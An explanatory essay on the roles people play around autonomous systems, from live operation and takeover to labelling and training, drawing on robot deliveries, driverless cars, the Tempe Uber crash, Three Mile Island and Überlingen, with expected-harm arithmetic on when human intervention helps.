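# When people should label and train an autonomous system rather than operate it

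## The roles a person can have around an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for long stretches without a person choosing each of its actions. Examples include delivery robots, driverless taxis, autopilots, and software agents that browse the web or write code. All of them need people to train them, and usually someone to watch them or answer when they get stuck. Someone may also go through the recordings afterwards and mark what the system should have done. These jobs take different amounts of time and skill and go wrong in different ways, so it matters which one a person spends their time on.

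Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long ranked systems by how much they leave to the person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely operated undersea machines. The SAE J3016 levels of driving automation now rank cars in the same way. These scales describe the person on duty and have no level for someone who steers the machine without operating it, by changing how it will behave later.

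Delivery robots show both kinds of work on a small scale. Woowa Brothers, the company behind the Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, has run robots from a shop in Seoul's Gangnam District since February 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. These are the company's own figures. The robots travel more than 7,000 kilometres autonomously each month, so people intervene over roughly 56 kilometres. Distance probably understates the human share, since a robot waiting for help at an obstacle isn't moving. The fieldwork in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) also found operators quietly following street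 robots that seemed to be navigating on their own, an arrangement the paper calls "staged autonomy".

### State, action, policy and trajectory

Suppose one such robot, carrying groceries, comes to a van blocking the pavement. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the positions and speeds of the robot, the van, the pedestrians and the passing cars, and the charge left in the battery. The robot observes only part of the state through its cameras and range sensors, and can't see what is behind the van, for example. An *action* is something the robot can do at the next step. Here it can wait, turn back and use the other side of the street, or roll down the kerb and pass the van in the road.

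The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that maps what the system observes to what it does. Write s for the state (pretending for the moment that the robot observes all of it), a for an action, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks a in s. At the van, the robot's policy might give 0.2 to waiting, 0.1 to turning back and 0.7 to the road. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from the shop to the customer's door, and its probability is a product:

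p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

The p terms give the chance of events in the street, such as a car coming round the corner once the robot has left the kerb. Only the π terms describe the robot's choices, so a person who wants a better trajectory can do one of two things. They can replace the policy's action with their own at some step. This changes the current delivery but leaves π as it was, so tomorrow the same robot at the same van will again have a 0.7 chance of going onto the road. Or they can change π, which doesn't help the current delivery but alters the factors in every later trajectory, on every robot that runs the same policy, whether the change is good or bad.

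### Six roles at one blocked pavement

A person can *operate* the robot, choosing all its actions while it runs, either from beside it or from a desk with a video link. The person, not the policy, steers it around the van.

More often the robot drives itself and a person watches. If the robot creeps towards the kerb and the watcher stops it or steers it back, this is called an *intervention*, or takeover. It depends on the watcher noticing the problem in time and understanding it. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of delivery robots, describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which remote staff supervise the robots through video streamed over public networks and help at places such as road crossings and blocked paths.

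With *approval*, the robot stops at the kerb, sends its proposal to pass the van in the road, and waits for a person to reply yes or no. With a *live answer*, the person provides information and the robot chooses what to do. For example, the robot might send a picture and ask whether the van is about to leave. If the person sees a driver getting in and says yes, the robot can act on that at once, perhaps by waiting half a minute and then going straight on.

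Labelling happens after the delivery. A person opens the recording hours or weeks later and marks that the robot should have turned back. This *label* is a judgement about a situation or an action, stored so that the system can learn from it. The labeller can replay the scene, see what happened next, and ask a colleague. After the next round of training, the policy might give turning back a probability of 0.6 at that van and, if the training generalises, a higher probability than before at skips, scaffolding and other things that block pavements.

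Finally, a person can *set the rules or the training* without making a decision about any particular van. They might ban the robots from roads with speed limits above 30 kilometres an hour, send a team to record more blocked pavements, or change the score that training rewards.

These roles differ in whether the person's input changes the world immediately or only affects the system's later behaviour, and in who decides when the person and the system disagree.

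| Role | When the input takes effect | Who decides in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Now | The person |
| Taking over | Now | The person, if they act in time |
| Approving | Now | The person can refuse; the system chose what to propose |
| Live answer | Now, if the system uses it | Depends on the design: a reply may bind the system or merely inform it |
| Labelling | After retraining | The system, in each later case, under a policy that the label helped to shape |
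| Setting rules or training | In every later case they cover | The person, where a hard rule applies; otherwise the trained policy |

The table sorts uses of a person's input, and one act can have two uses. A takeover that the robot records can later serve as a label, as can a refusal or an answer. However, a label that is never used in training has no effect.

People can partly choose how much of the live work to do themselves. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make this argument for software agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They imagine an agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and they vary only the user's role. An *operator* plans the work and gets search suggestions and code completions from the agent. A *collaborator* splits the tasks with the agent and can take over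 its share at any time. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and may pause it, but may be unable to take control. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot get past or needs approval for something consequential. An *observer* has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The agent's capability therefore doesn't determine the user's role, since a very able agent can consult its user before every step and a less able one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job.

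Four of those five roles have a fairly close counterpart in the blocked pavement example. The observer has less control than the watcher who takes over, because the observer can only switch the system off. But all five roles describe someone present during the run, so none covers the person who labels the logs the following week. Feng and colleagues do acknowledge that live involvement can make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow and the user introduces errors that the agent would have avoided.

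### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight usually use two phrases for the roles a person can have while a system is running. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot proceed until they act, as when it needs their approval. A person is *on the loop* if the system proceeds while they watch and may step in, as when they monitor a bank of screens with a stop button within reach. Baemin's operators seem to have moved from being on the loop towards being in it. Lee reports that the monitoring system used to require them to watch every robot continuously and now gives them a specific task when a robot needs intervention. An operator who was once on the loop for two or three robots is now responsible for twenty, and is in the loop for about a minute with whichever one has stopped to wait.

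Usage is looser than those definitions suggest. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies "in the loop" to people who take an active part in the system's operating cycle. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses it in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* to mean that the system does what a human tells it to. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a paper on content moderation, notes that the phrase often refers to interactive training, in which a person's input improves the model. A company that promises a human in the loop may therefore mean someone who can veto the system's next action or someone who labels its past actions.

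Chiodo and colleagues offer a stricter test of how much a live person contributes. They treat the system as an *oracle machine*, a term from the theory of computation for a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (here, the person) and continue with the reply. A question is a *real query* only if different replies can lead to different outputs, and halting the machine does not count as an output. If none of the questions is a real query, the person is doing "trivial monitoring". If exactly one is, and the reply to it is the output, the person performs an "endpoint action". Several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance, make an "involved interaction". In their example of a route planner, the driver does trivial monitoring when offered one route to accept or reject, and performs an endpoint action when choosing between the fastest route and the most economical. The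 interaction is involved if the planner is told that the driver wants to visit a sibling, requests details of when and with whom, and ends up recommending the train.

In the van example, an approval button counts as trivial monitoring under this test if a "no" only stops the robot, however carefully the person looks before pressing it. If the robot is programmed to try the other side of the street after a "no", the same button carries a real query. "Trivial" refers here to the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the power to stop a process may be crucial for safety.

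### Whether the AI or the person decides

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, have a different objection to the phrase "human-in-the-loop". They think researchers apply it to many systems in which the human is in charge. They reserve it for systems where the AI makes the decisions and people correct it, advise it or label data for it. In their example, a person can flag an unsuitable clip to a video recommender, which takes the flag into account but still chooses what to show. In an *AI-in-the-loop* system, people decide and the AI assists. For example, software may assist a clinic that would still function without it. When a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee, the software suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes, and the physician either explains that the pain is acute or changes the prescription.

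This is close to the reverse of Christiano's usage, in which the human in the loop gives the orders. The distinction is useful because it affects how to test the system. Accuracy and similar scores suit a system in which the AI decides. Where a person decides, Natarajan and colleagues want the evaluation to cover the person and the software together and to measure results such as patients' health. The concern about trust also changes. An AI that learns from people needs some estimate of how credible they are, whereas a person who takes advice from an AI needs to be able to see the reasons for it.

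The person makes the decisions when operating a system, but the AI makes them when the person's role is labelling. It is harder to say who decides when a person approves the system's output. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection, in which software flags transactions and humans confirm them, as a task to automate. This suggests that, in their view, giving final approval is not enough to make a person the decision-maker.

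Natarajan and colleagues sort a dozen tasks in this way. They assign route planning to the AI and driving in dense urban traffic to human drivers, with AI help for collision avoidance, lane changes and cruise control. Yet driverless taxis now do that driving commercially. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that the company's service covered 14 cities in September 2026, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a fully autonomous ride. Nobody in the car drives, though distant staff can advise a car that is stuck. Natarajan and colleagues partly allow for this. They argue that automation works best in well-defined contexts and that the two kinds of system are nested, so an AI may suit a narrow task inside a broad human one. City driving has proved well enough defined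 for machines, at least where these taxis run. Where a task belongs in such a table therefore depends on what machines can do at the time as well as on the task.

### The claim and the opposing claim

As an autonomous system improves, people's roles may need to change, and their effort may do more good in labeling and training than in live control. Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa Brothers' robotics laboratory, described a related change to Lee, in which the company used data from daily deliveries to transfer decisions gradually from people to the system.

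Christiano's essay describes a purer version, the *human in the counterfactual loop*, which it adds to the usual three arrangements (fully autonomous, in the loop, on the loop). Whenever the system needs human feedback, it predicts what a person would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. It also consults the person at random, with a probability of, say, 0.001 percent, or once in a hundred thousand times. It acts on its prediction even then, so the reply can arrive long after the action. The person can therefore take hours over a decision that the machine made in seconds, and one person can oversee a great many machines. In the terms used above, the reply is a label. A companion essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, makes the same connection and argues that the analysis applies more or less directly to ordinary supervised learning, in which engineers collect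 and label data, train a model and then deploy it.

The opposing claim is that a person with authority over the running system can catch what training missed. Chiodo and colleagues favour setups with many real queries partly because each query gives a person another chance to find and fix a fault before the system produces its final output or behaviour. Lawmakers have reasoned similarly, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight. In the Arbital essay, Christiano concedes that a system with a weak grasp of human judgement may make errors that a human overseer would have caught. On the blocked pavement, a person at a screen might recognise a hazard that appears in none of the recordings, such as a power cable lying in the road behind the van, while the policy might drive over it.

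## How stepping in during live running can cause harm

A person who stops a robot from rolling over a power cable has to notice the cable, understand that it may be live, decide that stopping is better than continuing, use the right control in time, and later return control to the robot. An intervention can fail at any of these steps. Often the machine has already failed or a display has misled the person, so it takes some care to work out how much of the harm the intervention caused.

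### Noticing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour (72 km/h). An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators had the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

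| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down; looks up at about 1 second |
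| 0.2 | Alert sounds; gradual slowing planned | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not predict that the object would keep crossing. Uber's engineers built in the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

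While the car was moving, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where her phone was streaming a television show. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

Research on vigilance makes this less surprising. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and cockpits, concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That claim is stronger than Mackworth's results support, since his watchers still caught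 most of the double steps. But they had about a dozen to find in every half-hour, whereas the Tempe operator had completed her route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites evidence that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails, so monitoring tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable. Something similar can happen to people who approve the same kind of request all day.

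The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, an essay on the human factors of the crash, accepts almost all of the board's analysis but rejects that conclusion. If nobody can watch the same monotonous road attentively for 73 circuits, Green argues, the people who set up the task bear more of the responsibility than the operator. Green also thinks some normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian even with their eyes on the road.

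The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car left a curve, and would then have had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully in order to stop short of her. Many people would take longer than that to react, but the car only needed to slow down enough for her to get clear. Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking, which would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, and found that the car missed her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. A driver who braked equally hard at that moment would have had 2.5 seconds to react. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that an attentive driver would probably have saved her.

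Uber had switched off the Volvo system during autonomous driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. The design left emergency braking to a person, who wasn't looking and intervened far too late to help. The harm at Tempe therefore came from the machine's failure and the reliance on that person, not from turning the wheel.

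### Understanding

A person who notices a problem in time still has to work out what is happening. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to predict what the plant would do and plan their next actions, which they could not have done from current readings alone. Someone who has only been monitoring an automated plant lacks this background, so if they must act quickly, they do so with very little information. A controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, keeping the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. The person then has to take over when the fault is already too large for the controller to offset.

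In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system, whose role ranged from giving advice to deciding alone, and then continue without it when it failed. People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after the failure, and the delay was associated with lower *situation awareness*, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what it implies. Under full automation, participants had perceived the information well enough but understood less of it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that participants had received the information passively instead of working through it themselves. Participants who kept some control lost less situation awareness.

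Endsley's later paper with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), compared more ways of dividing a simulated control task between people and automation. Automating the last stage, carrying out the chosen option, improved performance most. But people who no longer did that part themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. A designer who measured performance only while the automation was working would therefore have chosen an arrangement that made recovery harder.

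Driving researchers have measured how long a *handover* takes. A handover is the passage of control between system and person, including the time the person needs to grasp the situation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the alert or the appearance of the hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across all conditions was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 45 miles an hour travels about 55 metres. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers who had had their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than those who had stayed alert, although the second figure rests on five or fewer studies.

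These averages probably understate how long drivers would take to respond on real roads. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the reported means exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues also point out that accidents come from the slowest responses, not the average one. They found that conditions with a higher average response time also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), but they decline to say how much warning would be safe.

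A short takeover time isn't always good either. It is measured to the moment the driver first touches a control, whether or not the driver has understood the situation. The NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, summarises a review of 51 studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis in which shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and more wandering within the lane. This is partly because urgent situations force drivers to respond both quickly and violently. Liang (2025) concludes from the analysis of 129 studies that longer warnings generally lead to longer takeover times and better driving afterwards. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review in which anything under 7 seconds was judged too short for a fully distracted driver. Seven seconds is still far less than the quarter of an hour in a plant control room, largely because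 a driver can often take in a stopped car at a glance, while nobody can understand the state of a nuclear reactor that quickly.

### Deciding

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed. A relief valve on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water kept escaping for more than two hours.

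About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The water level in the pressuriser was rising because water was rushing towards the open valve while steam formed elsewhere in the system. The operators relied on that level and concluded that the system had too much water, even though the falling pressure pointed to a leak. Their training had stressed never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because it would then lose the cushion of steam that controls the pressure. So they shut down one pump and throttled the other. The water later dropped below the top of the core, and about half of the core melted.

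The presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. On that account, turning it down was a *needless intervention*, one where the system's own action would have caused no harm, and it caused a great deal of harm. A stuck valve started the accident, but the emergency cooling was able to compensate for it until the operators turned the cooling down.

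The interface contributed to the accident along with the intervention. The light misled the operators, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes with no way to silence the unimportant ones. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, also with a relief valve stuck open, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned of it. Human intervention also ended the leak, when a supervisor who had come in that morning had a backup valve closed. The supervisor had the same instruments as the others but had not spent two hours believing there was too much water.

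### Acting

An operator who makes the right decision can still cause harm by carrying it out badly. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and swung back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when they have to take over. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong with the plant and the job is harder than usual.

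Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode. In one described by the NTSB, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator's action directly caused that collision but may have prevented a head-on one, and the NTSB's account is too short to show whether it did.

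At Überlingen, in southern Germany, people acted promptly and the result was worse than if they had done nothing. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision warning system whose units coordinate by radio so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict less than a minute before the aircraft would meet, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb. They followed the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend, while the Boeing's crew followed their TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

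The controller's instruction was reasonable on its own, because it would have separated the two aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. But the controller couldn't see what TCAS had advised, and TCAS couldn't take account of a spoken instruction. The controller was also covering two workstations while a colleague rested. The visual conflict alert was out of service for maintenance, and controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger, couldn't get through because of telephone trouble. Those failures explain why the instruction came late, but the German investigators pointed to incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS to explain why the crew followed it over the automatic warning. TCAS itself worked, and the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed it.

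The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common rules for flying, then made explicit which instruction takes precedence. A pilot who receives a TCAS instruction to climb or descend must follow it at once, even if a controller has said the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The crew tells the controller, who must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The rule shifts authority from the controller to TCAS for those few seconds. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves in most aircraft, but Airbus has since introduced an autopilot mode that can fly it for them.

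### Handing back

After an intervention, the person has to return control, and for a while the person and the system may each be doing part of the job. Bainbridge concluded from earlier experiments that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

Taking manual control can remove an automatic protection without the operator realising it. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died. During the approach, the pilot had disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back by hand, which put the automatic throttle into a mode where it no longer maintained the aircraft's speed. The throttle was working as designed, but the crew believed it was still maintaining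 speed. With a clearer display, they might have realised it was not. Investigators faulted the crew's flying and monitoring, as well as the complexity of the automation and the way its documentation described it.

Most handovers of control are uneventful. For example, about 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car's software warned that it was disengaging. The operator took the wheel three seconds later and switched the automation back on ten seconds after that, without incident. She did not control the car again before the collision.

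### Crashes with and without a safety driver

Individual accidents can show how an intervention causes harm, but not how often it happens. For automated cars in the United States, the closest thing to a count comes from the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Almost all involved systems at Levels 4 and 5, the highest on the SAE scale, which do all the driving within their limits. Among the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, the share with no safety driver on board rose from 5 percent in the second half of 2021 to 89 percent in the first half of 2025.

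For two common types of crash, the analysis records whether the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle or was hit by it.

| Who was driving at impact | Same-direction sideswipes in which the automated vehicle did the hitting | Reversing crashes in which it did the hitting |
|---|---|---|
| System, no safety driver | 8 of 242 | 5 of 168 |
| System, with a safety driver | 1 of 30 | 1 of 19 |
| Safety driver, after deliberately disengaging the system | 8 of 24 | 2 of 8 |
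| Safety driver, system not engaged for another reason | 1 of 7 | 2 of 6 |

After a deliberate disengagement, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in a third of the sideswipes, compared with about 3 percent when it had no safety driver. Safety drivers take over when trouble is coming, and a driver who swerves away from one vehicle may well clip another, so this difference doesn't establish that taking over makes cars hit things. The counts are also tiny. In one narrative that Espeland quotes, the operator took over and reversed to escape a vehicle that was backing towards the car, but the vehicle hit it anyway, so the takeover neither caused nor prevented the crash.

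Comparing the totals with and without safety drivers would be even worse. Espeland, who makes no safety claims from the data, notes that driverless crashes rose as driverless cars covered more miles, and the analysis gives no mileage from which to calculate a rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require standardised reporting of miles travelled for this kind of reason. Companies also tend to put safety drivers in the cars whose software they trust least. Finally, crash data leave out takeovers that prevented a crash, so they can't show whether interventions help on balance.

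The record has further gaps for ordinary cars with partial automation, which the driver must supervise all the time. The NTSB investigated crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia that involved Ford's driver assistance. It found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where their information came from, and that NHTSA's data on such crashes was probably incomplete.

### What better alarms, displays and training can repair

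Many of these failures look fixable. A light showing the valve's true position might have prevented the meltdown at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install such indicators and to rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms operators could see, so that a crew could respond correctly before diagnosing the fault. No American commercial reactor has had a core melt since, but too much else changed after 1979 to credit the displays alone.

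The driving experiments allow a cleaner test. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, alerting drivers cut the average takeover time by 0.58 seconds compared with no alert. Using sound instead of a visual signal alone cut it by 1.41 seconds, though this estimate rests on few studies. Practice helped about as much as a good alarm. Drivers responded a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first, so Zhang and colleagues recommended putting effort into training drivers instead of inventing new kinds of alert. They also called for better sensors to give drivers more time. These results cover only how quickly drivers took over, and drivers who take over faster may still steer the wrong way.

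Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in each car, having removed that position about five months before the crash. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Its engineers moved their radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking, which works whether or not the operator is paying attention, could stay on. They also gradually removed the one-second pause. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the problem of oversight. The evidence for the braking is stronger. It comes from Volvo's simulation and from a closed-course test in which Thatcham Research, a British safety centre, recreated the crash with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

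By 1983, Bainbridge had proposed most of the general remedies and described the problems with each. Alarms can replace constant monitoring, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed, and too many flashing red lights confuse operators. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Simulators keep skills alive and can teach general strategies, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If there isn't one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

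For slower failures, Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice regularly on a simulator. This gets more expensive as the automation improves. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms learn the process during their ordinary work, but if the plant almost never needs them, the owner has to pay separately for nearly all of that experience.

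## When an intervention lowers expected harm

An intervention swaps one risk for another. If the person leaves the system alone, harm follows when the system's action is wrong. If the person steps in, harm follows when their own action is wrong or when the handover goes badly. Write q for the system's error rate in the cases where the person steps in, e for the person's error rate in those same cases, and h for the added risk of the handover. Suppose for now that every mistake does the same amount of harm, L, whoever makes it. Leaving the system alone then costs q × L on average, and stepping in costs (e + h) × L, provided e and h are small enough to add. L cancels, so stepping in lowers expected harm only if

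e + h < q

The value of q should be the system's error rate in the situations where the operator intervenes, which can be much higher than its overall error rate. A delivery robot might make a harmful choice in one situation out of 10,000 overall, but in half of those where an operator sees it rolling towards a kerb with traffic coming. An operator who makes more mistakes than the robot does overall can therefore still reduce expected harm by choosing the right moments to intervene. If they intervened at random, q would equal the robot's overall error rate, and they would help only if they were safer than the robot, counting the risk of the handover. Similarly, e should be the operator's error rate during takeovers, because their record in ordinary driving is a poor predictor of it.

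### A monitor who catches nine errors in ten

A hypothetical system encounters a million situations and would cause harm in 100 of them. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 errors but also intervenes needlessly in 0.5 percent of the remaining situations, and 2 percent of all interventions cause harm.

The monitor misses 10 errors. It intervenes about 5,090 times, including about 5,000 times when no intervention was needed, and 2 percent of all its interventions cause harm, which adds 102 harms. The total is 112 harms, compared with 100 without monitoring.

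By most standards this monitor is good at the job, catching nine in ten errors and not intervening in 99.5 percent of harmless situations. But harmless situations are so much more common than errors that only 90 of the 5,090 interventions, or 1.8 percent, were in response to a real error. That is about 180 times the system's overall error rate of 0.01 percent, but still below the 2 percent risk that each intervention carries.

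In general, let N be the number of situations, p the system's overall error rate, d the share of errors the monitor catches, f the share of harmless situations in which they step in, and c the share of interventions that cause harm (e and h together). Then

harms with the monitor = N × [p(1 − d) + c(dp + f(1 − p))]

The first term counts the errors the monitor misses, and the second counts the harm done during interventions. The table applies the formula to the monitor above, to a more restrained monitor, and to the restrained monitor watching a better system.

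| System errors per million | Needless interventions | Interventions that met a real error | Harms without the monitor | Harms with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% of harmless situations | 1.8% | 100 | about 112 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 100 | about 32 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 10 | about 21 |

The only change between the first two rows is that the monitor leaves the system alone more often, and harms fall by more than two thirds. Between the second and third rows, the monitor stays the same but the system improves tenfold, and the monitor goes from preventing most of the harm to doubling it. With these values, the restrained monitor increases expected harm once the system makes fewer than about 23 errors per million. To still reduce harm after the tenfold improvement, the monitor would have to intervene in fewer than 0.044 percent of harmless situations. Human monitors probably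 get worse as the system improves, since people watch less well when a system rarely fails.

The totals depend heavily on the assumption that 2 percent of interventions cause harm. If only 1 percent did, the first monitor would lower the total from 100 to 61. The totals also average over good and bad interventions, so a monitor who helps on balance may still do harm by intervening in doubtful cases, where q is lowest. In that case, the monitor would help more by not intervening in them.

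### Unequal stakes

Mistakes rarely cost the same. Let L_s be the harm when the system errs, L_i the harm when an intervention goes wrong, and k the cost of every intervention even when nothing goes wrong, such as the operator's time and the delay. Stepping in now pays only if

q × L_s > c × L_i + k

Suppose the system's errors are ten times as harmful as the monitor's, perhaps because the system would hit pedestrians while clumsy takeovers scrape bumpers. Counting the less harmful kind of error as one unit and ignoring k, the first monitor in the table reduces the harm from 1,000 units to about 202. The 90 useful interventions prevent more harm than the 5,000 needless ones cause. If the monitor's errors are instead ten times as harmful as the system's, as when an operator turns down a reactor's emergency cooling, even the restrained monitor raises the harm from 100 units to about 228.

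Expected harm also depends on what the person does after stepping in. Stopping a delivery robot on a wide pavement delays it by a few minutes, while stopping it halfway across a road may be worse than whatever it was about to do. A designer can therefore make interventions less harmful by giving the person a safer control, even if the person gets no better at judging when to use it.

### Experiments in which the person has the last word

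Most experiments on people working with AI give the person the final decision in every case, which involves them more than occasional intervention would. These experiments still show what a person's judgement adds to a machine's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

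Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison is a little harsh, because picking the higher of two noisy scores after the fact tends to overstate how well the better one performs. Splitting the experiments by whether people or the AI did better alone is more useful for deciding whether to put a person in charge of a capable system. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

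Vaccaro and colleagues single out a set of experiments that shows this while holding the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy constant. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In every 100 reviews, then, the participants spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with its advice 90 percent, so they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. The arithmetic in the table probably contributes too, since a stronger AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more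 right answers to spoil.

The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference, although both are popular remedies. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

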